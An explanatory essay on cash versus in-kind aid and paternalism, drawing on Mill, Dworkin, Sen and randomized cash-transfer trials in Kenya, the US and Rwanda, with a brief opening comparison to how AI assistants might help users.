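# Should helpful AI widen people's options or deliver outcomes it has chosen for them?

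## Two ways to help: giving means or giving results

A helper can give people means, such as money, tools or information, to use as they see fit, or can give them a result the helper has already chosen, such as a meal, a vaccination or a house in a new village. Governments, charities and foreign aid agencies have long done both, and economists and philosophers have debated which is better, mostly as a question of cash versus goods. People who design AI assistants now face a similar choice. An assistant can lay out what a user could do, or estimate what would be best for the user and work towards that.

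Widening a person's options means adding to what they can do or have and letting them choose. Delivering a chosen outcome means bringing about a result the helper has picked, whether or not the person would have picked it. Most real help falls somewhere between the two.

Suppose a man has lost his job and his sister worries that he is eating badly. She could give him $50 a week to spend as he likes, which would be an unconditional cash transfer if a government did it. She could give him a $50 supermarket card instead, a voucher that only buys groceries. She could pay him the $50 only in weeks when he goes to a cooking class. Governments run conditional cash transfers like this, often requiring school attendance or health checks. She could bring him groceries she has chosen, which economists call an in-kind transfer. Or she could take his bank card and do all his shopping, whether or not he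 agrees.

He can turn down any of the first four offers and be where he was before, so each one, however narrow, adds to his choice set. His choice set is everything he could actually have or do, given his means and circumstances. When she takes the bank card, she removes options he already had. The ranking from cash to grocery bag is only approximate. A man who was going to spend $50 at the supermarket anyway loses nothing by getting the card instead of cash, while the cooking class may take up an evening he needed for something else.

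### Comparing cash with goods

Economists compare cash with goods by looking at what a household can buy. Suppose a household has 100 a month, spends 40% of whatever it has on food, and cannot resell a gift of food.

| Help received | Food | Other things |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 |
| Cash of 30 | 52 | 78 |
| Food worth 30 | 52 | 78 |
| Cash of 80 | 72 | 108 |
| Food worth 80 | 80 | 100 |

The small parcel works exactly like cash. The household would want 52 of food if it had 130 to spend, so it takes the 30, buys another 22 and spends the rest of its money on other things. With the large parcel, the household gets 80 of food but would choose only 72 if it had 180 in cash, and it can't turn the extra 8 into shoes or rent. On these figures, a gift of food starts to limit the household's choices once it is worth more than about 67.

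How much the household loses depends on its tastes. Under the textbook formula for tastes that leads people to spend a fixed share of their budget on each good, food worth 80 is as good to the household as 79.3 in cash, a loss of less than 1%. A parcel worth 150 is as good as only about 130 in cash, a loss of 13%. So the economic case against giving goods is weak for modest amounts of something people buy anyway, and stronger when the gift is larger or differs more from what they would have bought.

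In *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, a review of the economics, Currie and Gahvari (2008) identify two conditions behind this kind of comparison. The first is a ban on resale, because goods that people can sell are effectively cash. The second is whether people can top up what they receive with their own money. A household with food stamps can buy more food, but a family in free public housing of a fixed size cannot add a room. In the housing case, everyone would rather have the cash, except a family that would have rented exactly that flat.

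Judged by the recipient's own preferences, then, cash is never worse than goods of equal cost and is sometimes better. Yet governments give a great deal of aid as goods and services. When Currie and Gahvari wrote, only about a third of US transfer payments were in cash, and the share was much lower without Social Security, the public pension system. In 2002, 93% of US public spending on children, including spending on schools and colleges, was on goods and services. Four reasons for this recur in the literature.

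The oldest is paternalism. A giver may believe that the household ought to eat 80 of food, not 72, in which case the distortion in the last row of the table is the purpose of the programme. But a paternalist who sends the small parcel achieves no more than cash would, because the household spends less of its own money on food and more on other things.

A second reason is the effect on other people. Aid for a child usually passes through the parents, who may not give the child's interests full weight, and too little schooling can slow a country's growth as well as harm the pupil. The people affected also include donors, since taxpayers may care whether the poor are fed and housed but much less whether they are content. Currie and Gahvari give an example of a rich person who has 525 and a poor person who has 100, where the rich person gets some satisfaction from the poor person's consumption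 of food. By their formula, the best arrangement is to tax the rich person 125 and give the poor person 125 of food, which leaves the poor person 100 for everything else. Given 125 in cash instead, the poor person would have spent 112.5 on food and 112.5 on everything else. The food ranks above cash only because the formula counts the donor's satisfaction as a benefit. That may explain why voters support food programmes, but it is odd to call this help when the poor person would have preferred the money.

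An agency that cannot check incomes may also avoid giving cash because many well-off people would claim to be poor to get it. Far fewer of them will apply for a small flat, plain food or a benefit that takes a morning of queueing. This method works only if the inconvenience puts off the rich more than the poor. It also requires the agency to make the help worse on purpose, although the agency does not claim to know what is good for the people who receive it.

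Prices are the last of the four. Cash given to a whole village raises demand for food, and if few traders reach the village, prices may go up for everyone, including neighbours who received nothing. Food brought in by truck adds to supply and pushes prices down. A sack of rice also feeds as many people after the price doubles, while a fixed sum of money buys half as much rice.

Currie and Gahvari conclude that paternalism and donors' preferences are the leading explanations overall, while the other reasons fit particular programmes and politics plays some part. Their finding is mainly about why governments give goods. Whether governments are right to do so depends on what, if anything, is wrong with paternalism.

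### Paternalism and Mill's two arguments

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin proposes that an act towards another person is paternalistic if it meets three conditions: it interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented to it, and whoever does it does so only because they believe it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote that person's good. The sister who takes the bank card meets all three conditions.

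Her bag of groceries is harder to classify, because it is not clear that a gift interferes with anyone's liberty. Dworkin gives a similar example, in which a father doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money and has lost no liberty, yet the father has plainly put his own judgement in place of the child's. Much aid is like this, and a wider definition suits it better, in which paternalism means limiting or steering a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good.

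Steering can be very light. An employer that enrols its staff in a pension plan but lets them opt out with a form leaves their options intact and changes only what happens if they do nothing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler called such devices nudges and defended them as a paternalism that preserves freedom of choice.

It also matters whether the helper is correcting people's means or their ends. In Dworkin's terms, a weak paternalist overrides only people's choice of means, when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist will override the ends as well. A weak paternalist may step in if the brother wants to be healthy and wrongly believes that fruit juice is a balanced diet, but only a strong one may do so if he knows the risks and prefers the takeaways.

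John Stuart Mill made the classic case against this in *On Liberty* (1859). He gave two arguments, which fail under different conditions.

Mill's first argument is about knowledge. An ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and has more at stake in them. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and they are apt to apply even true ones to the wrong person. Mill therefore warns in *On Liberty* that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". Elsewhere in the book he compares lives to boots, which fit a man only if they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. This is an empirical argument about who is likely to be right, so it loses its force when a helper knows something about a particular recipient that the recipient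 does not.

Mill's other argument would hold even then. He wrote that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is the best in itself. He thought so partly because judgement, foresight and self-control develop through use, and people use them only when they make choices. Someone whom others steer down a good path all his life may come to no harm and still be less of a person for it. Mill also thought that running one's own life is itself part of a good life, and a helper cannot supply that part.

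Dworkin examined both strands in an earlier essay. He argued that the first, which rests on good and bad results, cannot support the nearly absolute ban on paternalism that Mill wanted, because interference will sometimes do more good than harm. He took the second, which rests on the value of free choice, more seriously as a ground for the ban, but held that it too allows a significant range of justified interference.

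Mill allowed a good deal of intervention. He excluded children from his argument, and he thought people should offer one another advice and even press it on them. He would have let a bystander seize a man about to step onto a damaged bridge if there was no time to warn him. On the reading Dworkin calls soft paternalism, the bystander may hold the man only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. Mill objected to compulsion, and a charity that sends rice instead of money compels nobody. His point about knowledge still applies in full, since a charity can misjudge what a family needs as badly as any legislature. His point about running one's own life applies with less force, because the family can refuse the gift.

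### What Sen adds

The household in the table that received food worth 30 ended up with the same purchases as it would have made with cash. Most economists would say that it lost nothing. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen questions this way of judging in his lecture *Freedom of Choice* (1987). Standard theory values a budget only by the best combination of goods in it, so a consumer who lost every other combination would count as equally well off. But the household had less freedom with the parcel than it would have had with cash. With 130 in cash, it could have spent only 20 on food for a month and put 110 towards a daughter's exam fees, which was impossible when 30 came as food. Sen treats how much freedom a person has and how much that freedom matters to their well-being as separate questions, and thinks economists have tended to skip the first because they assumed an answer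 to the second.

Sen (1988) gives the example of hunger in *The Concept of Development*. A person who fasts and a person who has nothing to eat may be in the same physical state, but fasting includes the choice not to starve, so someone too poor to eat cannot fast. Sen calls the things a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, *functionings*. A person's *capability* is the set of combinations of functionings they can choose from, which gives them a real freedom to achieve states and activities they have reason to value. The two people in the example have the same functioning where food is concerned but different capabilities, because only the one who is fasting could choose to eat.

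This is only partly an argument for cash, because money is a means and people differ in what they can do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) uses the standard example of a bicycle. It gives mobility to someone who has learned to ride, but much less to someone with a physical impairment, to a woman in a place where custom forbids women to cycle, or to anyone without a decent road. Similarly, a cash grant does less for people's health in a district without a clinic.

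Governments can therefore widen what people are able to do by providing particular goods. Sen cites Sri Lanka, where in 1984 income per head was $360 and life expectancy was 70 years, compared with $2,340 and 54 years in South Africa. He credits Sri Lanka's long life expectancy to public food distribution and health care. The Sri Lankan government introduced free or subsidised food in 1942 and greatly expanded medical services in the same decade, and the annual death rate fell from 20.6 per thousand in 1940 to 12.6 in 1950. Other economists, looking at the years after 1960, found nothing exceptional in the country's record; Sen replied that the large gains had come earlier. The dates fit his account, but the food, the medical services and the campaign against malaria all arrived together, so we cannot tell from the dates how much each contributed.

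Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum aim at capabilities and leave people to decide what to do with them, partly to avoid paternalism, since this leaves open many kinds of good life. This does not remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide which capabilities a programme will pay for, and the Encyclopedia's entry notes that some paternalism may be unavoidable or even desirable.

### Four tests

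These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any piece of help. Who knows better, the helper or the recipient? Can anyone undo a mistake? Who else does the help affect? Does it respect the recipient?

Evidence can settle a good part of Mill's first argument. If a charity gives money to villages that ask for it and finds them richer two years later, the villages that asked may have been more enterprising to begin with. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning people or villages to treatment at random. With enough of them, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute later differences to the treatment, allowing for chance. Randomizing whole villages rather than households also lets them detect effects on neighbours, such as rising prices. To compare results on different scales, such as test scores and children's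 heights, they often report them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a quantity varies from one person to another. A trial that compares cash with goods of equal cost is about as direct a test of Mill's first argument as anyone is likely to get, at least for the outcomes researchers choose to measure.

The case for letting people choose is stronger when they can recover from their mistakes. A family that wastes one month's cash can spend the next month's better. There is more reason to step in when the harm would be permanent, as when a child could die of a preventable disease. Even Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because that one choice would give up all their later ones. But helpers can make permanent mistakes too. If an agency moves a village and demolishes the old houses, the villagers can't return to them, and they will suffer most of the harm if the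 agency has judged wrongly.

*On Liberty* limits a person's freedom where their conduct causes definite damage, or a definite risk of it, to someone else. In Mill's example, society may blame a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his family, but only for failing the family, not for the extravagance itself. Applied to aid, this limit separates what a parent spends on a child from what he spends on himself. It also covers harm to neighbours who never took part in the programme but have to shop in the same market.

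Trials are least useful for judging whether help respects people. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant hold that denying adults their own decisions, even mistaken ones, treats them "as simply means to their own good". On that view, the sister with the bank card wrongs her brother even if his health improves. Researchers can ask people whether they would rather have had the money and whether they felt listened to. But how much their objections should weigh against a better-fed child is a moral question, and people who agree on every measured result can still disagree about it.

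## Cash with no conditions in Kenya and the United States

GiveDirectly, a charity founded in 2009, sends money to poor households by mobile phone, tells them they can spend it however they like, and promises nothing further. Few forms of foreign aid come closer to simply widening people's options. GiveDirectly started work in Kenya in 2011, and economists have since run two randomized trials of its payments in the west of the country.

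### The first trial

Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro ran the first trial in Rarieda, a district where many families lived under thatch. GiveDirectly used thatched roofs to identify poor households. The researchers randomly chose 60 of 120 villages, then randomly chose half of the eligible households in those villages, 503 of them, to receive money. Another 505 eligible households there received nothing. A third group of 432 households lived in the other 60 villages, where nobody received anything.

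The lottery also determined how much a household got, whether the money came at once or in nine monthly instalments, and whether a couple's transfer went to the wife or the husband. Adjusted for Kenya's lower prices, the small transfer was worth $404 and the large one $1,525, or about $300 and $1,000 at the exchange rate. All other dollar figures for this trial are adjusted the same way. The average transfer, $709, was almost two years' spending for one person.

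Nine months after the payments began, recipient households were spending $193 a month, compared with $158 among neighbours who received no money. They spent 19% more on food overall and 39% more on meat and fish. Medical spending was 38% higher, school spending 23% higher, and spending on weddings, funerals and other social events 56% higher. Recipients also owned $302 (61%) more in roofs, livestock, furniture and savings. GiveDirectly had used thatched roofs to identify poor families, and many of them used the money to replace the thatch with metal. By then, 40% of recipients had a metal roof, compared with 16% of the neighbours.

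A common worry about giving people cash is that they will spend it on alcohol. Recipients reported spending slightly less on alcohol and tobacco than their neighbours did, though the differences could easily be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a rise in alcohol spending of about a dollar a month, on a base of just over six dollars. Because people may understate their drinking to an interviewer, the researchers also used an indirect method. They read some people a list of five ordinary activities and asked only how many they had done that week, and read others the same list with drinking added. The difference between the average counts estimates the share of people who drank, without anyone having to admit it. This method is imprecise, but it also showed no increase.

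Recipients were 0.16 standard deviations happier and 0.26 standard deviations less stressed. Their levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not change on average, which may mean that cortisol is a noisy measure or that people gave answers they thought the researchers wanted. Health and schooling did not measurably improve. Farm and business revenue rose, but costs rose nearly as much and profits did not change.

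GiveDirectly still chose when families received the money, and this affected how they used it. Families paid monthly had more secure food supplies, while those paid all at once were more likely to buy a roof, probably because it is hard to save up for one from small instalments or to borrow against future payments. These differences look weaker after adjusting for the number of comparisons the researchers made.

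After three years, the results were much harder to interpret. Recipients had about $400 more in assets than neighbours who had received no cash, but compared with households in villages where nobody received cash, they were clearly ahead only on assets. The Center for Global Development's *Cash Transfers Cure Poverty. Side-Effects Vary. Symptoms May Return When Treatment Stops* (2018) reports that recipients were spending $235 a month, their neighbours $188, and households in the villages without cash $217. Either the cash had done recipients a little good and their neighbours real harm, or the $217 figure was wrong.

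Berk Özler, an economist at the World Bank, pointed out that both readings are awkward for supporters of cash. If the villages where nobody received cash are a fair comparison, the total effect of the programme was zero at best. If they are not, the trial cannot detect harm to neighbours, and believing in the gains requires assuming there was none.

That comparison had a real flaw. The researchers picked their households in the untouched villages a year late, after some families who would have qualified had replaced their thatched roofs, so those families were left out. But this doesn't obviously explain the result. Leaving out families who could afford a new roof should make the comparison group poorer, which would make the neighbours look better off, not worse.

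The Center for Global Development makes a stronger objection about scale. Only about nine in every hundred households got money. If the other 91 each lost nearly $30 a month, the programme would have been doing roughly $2,500 of damage a month for about $150 of benefit, and nobody had suggested how it could cause losses that large. GiveDirectly now claims only a lasting increase in assets from this trial and leaves the other long-run effects to future work.

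### A thousand dollars each, in 653 villages

Researchers designed the second trial to measure how cash transfers affect people who don't receive them. A lottery decided which of 653 villages GiveDirectly would pay. In those villages, every household with a thatched roof, a little over a third of all households, received $1,000, unadjusted for local prices, in three payments over eight months. More than 10,500 households got the money, most of it in 2015 and 2016. A second lottery varied the share of villages paid within clusters of about ten, so that GiveDirectly paid two-thirds of the villages in some clusters and one-third in others. Each transfer equalled about 75% of a recipient household's yearly spending, and together the transfers came to more than 15% of the local economy's yearly output, so any effect on prices or neighbours should have been visible.

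*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) found that households and firms outside the programme gained too. It estimated a local multiplier of 2.5, meaning that each dollar of aid raised income in the area by about $2.50. According to *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025), recipients spent 80 to 90 cents of each dollar within the first year or two, nearly all of it locally, which gave shopkeepers and labourers more to spend. A year and a half after the payments began, recipients were still spending 13% more than comparison households and had 26% more in assets. Households that received no cash also had higher wages and incomes and spent more. Prices rose by only 0.2% on average in areas that received more cash.

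That last number matters most for the argument about neighbours, because a multiplier that only reflected higher prices would be no gain. One plausible explanation is that village shops and mills had spare capacity and could serve more customers without charging more. However, the multiplier of 2.5 is a local figure, and the money came from donors abroad. A government that raised the same sum by taxing Kenyans would reduce spending elsewhere in the country. Paul Niehaus, one of the researchers, co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board when the results came out, as Egger and colleagues disclose.

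These results make serious harm to the neighbours in Rarieda seem less likely, though they don't rule it out. They also suggest that gains can last. Walker and colleagues, drawing partly on unpublished work, report that recipients in the second trial were still spending 10 to 13% more three to seven years after the transfers.

Neighbours fared much worse in the Philippines. The government's Pantawid programme pays roughly $20 a month to 4.5 million poor households. It requires school attendance and health checks, but the harm came through higher food prices, which unconditional cash can also cause. In the villages that a randomized trial assigned to the programme, the price of protein-rich foods rose by 6 to 8%. Families outside the programme had to pay the higher prices with no extra money, and stunting (being very short for one's age after long undernourishment) rose by 12 percentage points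 among their children.

Mexico's main cash programme, by contrast, had a negligible effect on food prices. The effect probably depends largely on how easily traders can bring in more food when demand rises. The Center for Global Development reports that researchers who studied the Philippine programme proposed that the government pay everyone in villages where cash already reaches a large majority. This would protect the neighbours who now get nothing, but it would cost more.

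Cash transfers can also hurt people who do not receive them, even if prices do not change. In a Malawian experiment with adolescent girls, those who received no cash reported more mental distress. In Rarieda, recipients' neighbours became less satisfied with their lives, at least for a while.

### Infant deaths

Few trials are large enough to detect a change in child deaths, which are rare even in poor countries. In 2023 fieldworkers returned to all 653 villages and asked women about every child they had given birth to, which gave Walker and colleagues records of 101,405 births over more than a decade. Among eligible families in comparison villages during the payment years, about 40 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday. Where families received cash and most villages around them did too, 19.5 fewer babies per 1,000 died, a fall of 48%. A simpler analysis, with less modelling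 of how effects spread between villages, gives a fall of 44%. Deaths before the age of five fell by 45% in the main analysis and 31% in the simpler one.

The timing of the payments mattered a great deal. Among families who were receiving money in the month of the birth, infant deaths fell by almost 40 per 1,000, which is nearly the entire usual rate. The payments had essentially no effect if the last one arrived before the final three months of pregnancy. Families seem to have spent the money quickly, even when they knew a baby was coming. After the payments stopped, infant deaths returned to the level in the comparison villages.

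Deaths from prematurity, birth complications and similar causes fell by 75%. The share of women giving birth in a hospital rose by 20 percentage points from 44%, in a region where a hospital delivery could cost more than twice as much as one in a health centre. But babies also survived more often in places nearly an hour's travel from a hospital, where hospital births barely increased, so hospital births don't explain all of the improvement.

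Rest was probably part of the reason. Women in late pregnancy or with a newborn worked 24 fewer hours a week, a drop of about half, if their household had received the money. Much of that work is physically hard. Men and other women did not cut their hours. Mothers of infants also had far fewer serious illnesses, and children went hungry less often. GiveDirectly had not asked anyone to rest, eat better or go to a hospital.

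A change in who had babies is very unlikely to explain the fall in infant deaths. Deaths fell most in the first nine months, among babies conceived before their mothers knew that any money was coming. Births did rise by about 10% for a time, but mostly after the second year.

Other doubts are harder to dismiss. Walker and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented 86 of the roughly 203 child deaths expected without it. The margin of error runs from about 30 to 140 deaths prevented, so the true reduction could be well below "roughly half". They relied on what families remembered, in some cases eight years later, and had not planned the analysis of working hours in advance. The method they had planned for studying the timing of payments implied that cash increased deaths at every stage of pregnancy and infancy, which contradicts the rest of the data. They concluded that the method was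 biased, for reasons other statisticians had already set out, and replaced it. The finding about timing depends on that change, though the main result does not.

A smaller trial in Rwanda provides weak support. Two children died in the group that received cash and 13 in the comparison group, but the difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for the other outcomes tested. Those children had also already been born when the money came, and the Kenyan payments did little for children at that stage.

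### What 72 programmes show

Kenya could be unusual, so results from elsewhere are useful. Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, pooled the randomized evaluations of 72 programmes in 34 low- and middle-income countries. Ten of the thirteen main outcomes clearly improved: total spending, food spending, income, the share of people working, school enrolment, food security, psychological wellbeing, total assets, financial assets and children's height for their age. The first version of the paper drew on 114 studies. The current one draws on 115 and reaches the same tally, according to the abstract that Knight (2026) reprints in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*.

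The other three were hours worked, children's weight for their age, and stunting. The estimates were all in the right direction, but the range of likely effects for each included zero. Height improved, while stunting did not clearly do so. This can happen when most children grow a little but few cross the cut-off for stunting, which records only whether a child falls below a set point on the same height scale.

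Recipients did not work less on average, which counts against the fear that cash makes people dependent. On drink and tobacco, Crosta and colleagues rely on an earlier review of 42 studies, most of which found no increase or a small drop. They also looked at programmes that labelled the money, for example as a "Child Grant", or offered a voluntary talk on nutrition. These did slightly better on food spending and wellbeing, but no better on school enrolment or children's growth, the outcomes one would expect a children's label to improve.

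The pooled figures are limited because few of the studies follow people for more than four years, and an average over recipients does not show how the cash affected their neighbors. Recipients' advantage can also disappear because other people catch up. In northern Uganda, the economist Chris Blattman found that people who had received grants were well ahead of the comparison group after four years but level with it after nine. According to the World Bank's Özler, Blattman called the grants a temporary acceleration. A few years of being better off are still worth having, though they fall well short of a permanent escape from poverty.

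### Two American trials

Trials in the United States have had weaker results. In 2018 and 2019, Baby's First Years recruited 1,000 low-income mothers in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and the Twin Cities of Minnesota soon after they gave birth. A lottery determined whether each mother received $333 or $20 a month. The researchers wanted to know whether money in the first years of life improves a child's development, and they specified in advance which outcomes they would test.

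When the children were about a year old, recordings from some of them provided weak evidence that the larger payments had increased the fast brain activity that some studies link to language and thinking skills. But Kimberly Noble and her colleagues reported in 2025 that at age four the two groups did not differ significantly in language, self-control, social and emotional problems or brain activity. Mothers who received the larger sum had spent more money on their children and more time on early learning activities with them, so they had not neglected the researchers' purpose.

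There are several possible reasons. The larger payment added about a fifth to a typical family's income, whereas the Kenyan transfer was worth three-quarters of a year's spending. The pandemic began when the children were babies or toddlers, and both groups then received government relief that may have hidden the effect of the difference in payments. Effects could also appear later. But the simplest explanation is that $313 a month does little for a four-year-old's test scores in a country where even poor children can usually see a doctor and attend school, and the trial gives no strong reason to reject it.

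Starting in late 2020, OpenResearch, a non-profit research group, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. All were between 21 and 40 when they joined the study. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and their colleagues began publishing the results in 2024.

Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. Their yearly income, excluding the transfer, was roughly $1,500 to $2,000 lower, or about one dollar less for every six to eight dollars they received. Most of the time they gained went to leisure. They generally did not move into better jobs. Stress and mental distress eased in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second. Recipients used more medical care, yet their physical health did not measurably improve. They spent about $300 more a month, mostly on food, rent and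 transport, and they gave more money to friends and relatives.

### What counts as success

The $36,000 given to each recipient in the OpenResearch study mostly did not lead to better careers or better health, which is disappointing if that was the money's purpose. But the recipients were adults who had been told the money was theirs. They bought food, paid rent, helped their relatives and took a little more time off, and it is hard to call any of these choices a mistake.

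One approach is to judge cash by the outcomes the giver hoped for. Donors have other uses for their money and are entitled to know what it achieves. Naming outcomes in advance, as the Baby's First Years team did, also stops researchers from searching the results for favorable findings. This approach especially suits children, since a baby has no say in how the money is spent.

The giver chooses the outcomes by which cash is judged. A donor who mainly wants to improve a four-year-old's vocabulary should compare cash with preschool or reading lessons, which may well do it more directly. A list of outcomes also leaves things out. In the second Kenyan trial, infant deaths fell most in the households that a statistical model predicted would gain least in spending and assets, so steering cash towards the families with the largest economic gains would have passed over those where infant deaths fell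 most. Walker and colleagues suspect that these families used part of the money to rest more, which a survey of purchases would not record. They had not planned this comparison in advance, and parts of it are statistically marginal, so it is more of a warning about such lists than a finding. Analysts routinely count shorter working hours as a loss, but in Kenya shorter hours around a birth may have helped babies survive.

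The other answer is to judge cash by what recipients chose. On this view, a transfer succeeds if it reaches people and adds to what they can do, and the metal roofs are a success because people wanted them. This fits both the reason for giving cash and Sen's point that a person's freedom to choose can grow even when their purchases stay the same.

By this standard, cash can hardly ever fail, because whatever people buy counts in its favour, including things they regret a month later. What people choose also depends on the options they have. Kenyan families whose money came too early in a pregnancy had usually spent it by the birth, and many would presumably have liked to have some left. The standard also leaves out people who did not make the choice, such as the Philippine children whose families could no longer afford the same food.

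One trial put the link between choice and benefit to a direct test. Before handing out any aid, the researchers behind *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* asked low-income Kenyans how much cash they would accept in place of a particular programme: farming advice, farm supplies or poultry. A lottery then gave each person either the programme or its cost in cash. People who happened to get the option they valued more were no better off in spending, food security, assets, psychological wellbeing or even their sense of autonomy, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out any sizeable benefit. (How cash compares with other kinds of aid is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

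This result counts against Mill's argument that people know best what suits them. People may have valued things the survey did not cover, and the Kenyan mothers' rest shows that this can happen. But the survey covered a lot, and a preference that has no detectable effect on how people live or feel is weak evidence that they knew better. The result does not affect Mill's other argument, that running one's own life has value even for a person who runs it no better than someone else would.

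For an adult spending money on his own life, the second answer seems closer to right, with some check on whether he later regrets his choice. A Texan who gives up an hour of overtime has no obligation to anyone to lower his blood pressure. The second answer works much less well when one person's choice decides what happens to another, and the hardest case is when a child's survival depends on that choice.

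Economists can estimate the value of saving a life from what people will pay for a small cut in the risk of death. In places as poor as rural Kenya, most estimates based on real purchases are below $5,000. Walker and colleagues show that at values below about $4,000, cash does more good per dollar than malaria medicine, even counting only the money handed over. When the multiplier and the children's lives are included, cash paid only to pregnant women does more good than the medicine at values up to about $11,500. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, uses weights that imply a value of about $88,000 for a young child's life, which makes the medicine much better than cash. The low estimates come from what recipients do with their own money, so the second answer seems to require using them. But people with almost nothing cannot pay much for anything, however badly they want it, and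 the children whose lives are at stake did not make the purchases.

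## Cash against food and nutrition programmes in Rwanda and Mexico

The Kenyan trials compared cash with no help at all, but aid agencies rarely face that choice. An agency that wants better-fed children usually has to choose between giving families money and running a programme for them, and comparing the two is fair only if they cost the same. If $500 in cash does more for a family than a $140 programme, the reason may simply be that more money was spent. Dividing each result by its cost doesn't solve the problem, because that assumes twice the money does twice the good, and among young Rwandans $750 did little more than $410.

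The relevant cost is what the donor spends, including offices, staff and transport. In Rwanda, USAID, then the US government's aid agency, funded a child nutrition programme called Gikuriro ("well-growing child"). The charity Catholic Relief Services helped develop and run it. Gikuriro taught families about nutrition, cooking, hygiene and vegetable gardens, set up savings groups, and gave some households seeds or small livestock. It cost about $142 per participating household. *Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2023) reports that a household that took part in everything received training and supplies worth about $70, only $5 of it in goods.

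### A nutrition programme against its cost in cash

Nobody knows exactly what a programme costs until it is over. The forecast for Gikuriro was $119 per household, so GiveDirectly sent cash in three sizes close to that figure, plus a much larger amount that it expected to give the best value for money. A lottery divided 248 villages into these groups:

| Help offered | Villages | Cash received per household | Donor's cost per eligible household |
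|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | – | – |
| Gikuriro | 74 | – | $124 |
| Small cash transfers | 22 | $41 | $54 |
| | 22 | $84 | $96 |
| | 22 | $117 | $121 |
| Large cash transfer | 34 | $532 | $517 |

Households were eligible if they had a child the government already knew to be malnourished, or if they were poor and included a child under five or a pregnant or breastfeeding woman. The last column averages over all eligible households, including some that never took part, which is why the large transfer seems to cost less than it delivered.

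McIntosh and Zeitlin then estimated what cash would have done at exactly Gikuriro's cost. Leaving out their adjustments for households' starting circumstances, the equation is:

outcome = comparison level + A × (any aid) + B × (Gikuriro) + C × (cost of cash − $124)

Each of the first two brackets equals 1 for households in villages offered the help named in it and 0 for everyone else, and the last term is zero outside the cash villages. So A is the effect of cash costing $124, B is the difference between the effect of Gikuriro and the effect of that cash, and C is the effect of each further dollar of cash. No village received cash costing exactly $124, but one group came within about $3 of it, so the answer depends little on the assumption that each further dollar adds the same amount.

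Thirteen months after the first survey, neither Gikuriro nor cash of equal cost had measurably changed children's growth, anaemia or the variety of food that households ate. Gikuriro hadn't improved health knowledge either, which is surprising for a programme that consisted largely of teaching. Household consumption was about 19% lower with Gikuriro than with equal-cost cash, but neither clearly raised consumption compared with no help.

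Where the two programmes had effects, the effects differed. Gikuriro roughly doubled savings, as one would expect from a programme that set up savings groups. Families given cash cut their debts by an estimated 73% and increased their productive assets by 30%, but mostly didn't save more.

Judged by interest rates alone, the families chose well in paying off debt rather than saving. The savings groups typically paid about 5% interest a year, while microfinance lenders charged 22% on average and informal lenders as much as 60% or more. Almost a third of eligible households had both savings and debts when the trial began, and most of them would have gained more by paying off a loan, though savings have other uses, such as ready money in an emergency. McIntosh and Zeitlin calculate that if a donor chooses Gikuriro over cash of equal cost, households consume about $28 less a month and owe $8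 more, but have $19 more in savings.

The large transfer did far more. Consumption and wealth rose, productive assets grew by 80%, and households ate from about half a food group more, on a base of 4.8. Children gained 0.09 standard deviations in height for their age and 0.07 in weight, and stunting fell by 6 percentage points from 50%. These gains in growth are small and only marginally significant, but they came within a year and on outcomes that Gikuriro was designed to improve. (This is also the trial behind the Rwandan figures on child deaths in the previous section.)

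The trial doesn't show that cash beats nutrition programmes in general. It didn't test a $517 version of Gikuriro, and a more successful programme in neighbouring Burundi cost around $700 per beneficiary. Gikuriro also started late, so families had experienced only eight or nine months of it by the final survey. A longer study wasn't possible because local governments wanted to extend the programme to the comparison villages straight afterwards. In three of seven versions of the analysis, Gikuriro did slightly better than equal-cost cash on children's height. The cash also came with some steering, since GiveDirectly handed out a flyer about child nutrition. For donors who want to improve child growth cheaply, McIntosh and Zeitlin suggest more direct methods than cash or Gikuriro, such as school meals or vitamin and mineral supplements.

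Donors often hesitate to give cash for fear that people will spend it in ways they later regret. *Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, examined this concern. Some households received their money at once, some monthly, and some could choose. Many of those with a choice wanted monthly payments. But people who had reported trouble with self-control, or with other people's claims on their money, gained no more than anyone else from monthly payments or from Gikuriro. This counts against even weak paternalism, in Dworkin's sense, because these people seemed most likely to need help in reaching their own ends.

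### Job training against cash

Children under five can't choose for themselves, so the dispute over a nutrition programme is partly between a donor and a parent. A second Rwandan trial dealt with young adults' own working lives. The programme, Huguka Dukore ("get trained and let's work"), was also funded by USAID. It offered up to three ten-week courses in work skills, running a business and a trade such as tailoring, often followed by an apprenticeship.

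The trial was a favourable test of training, because all 1,848 participants were poor and had signed up for the programme. They drew coloured tokens from a sack at public lotteries, which assigned 485 people to training, 672 to cash grants of between $317 and $750, and 203 to both training and $410. The other 488 received neither.

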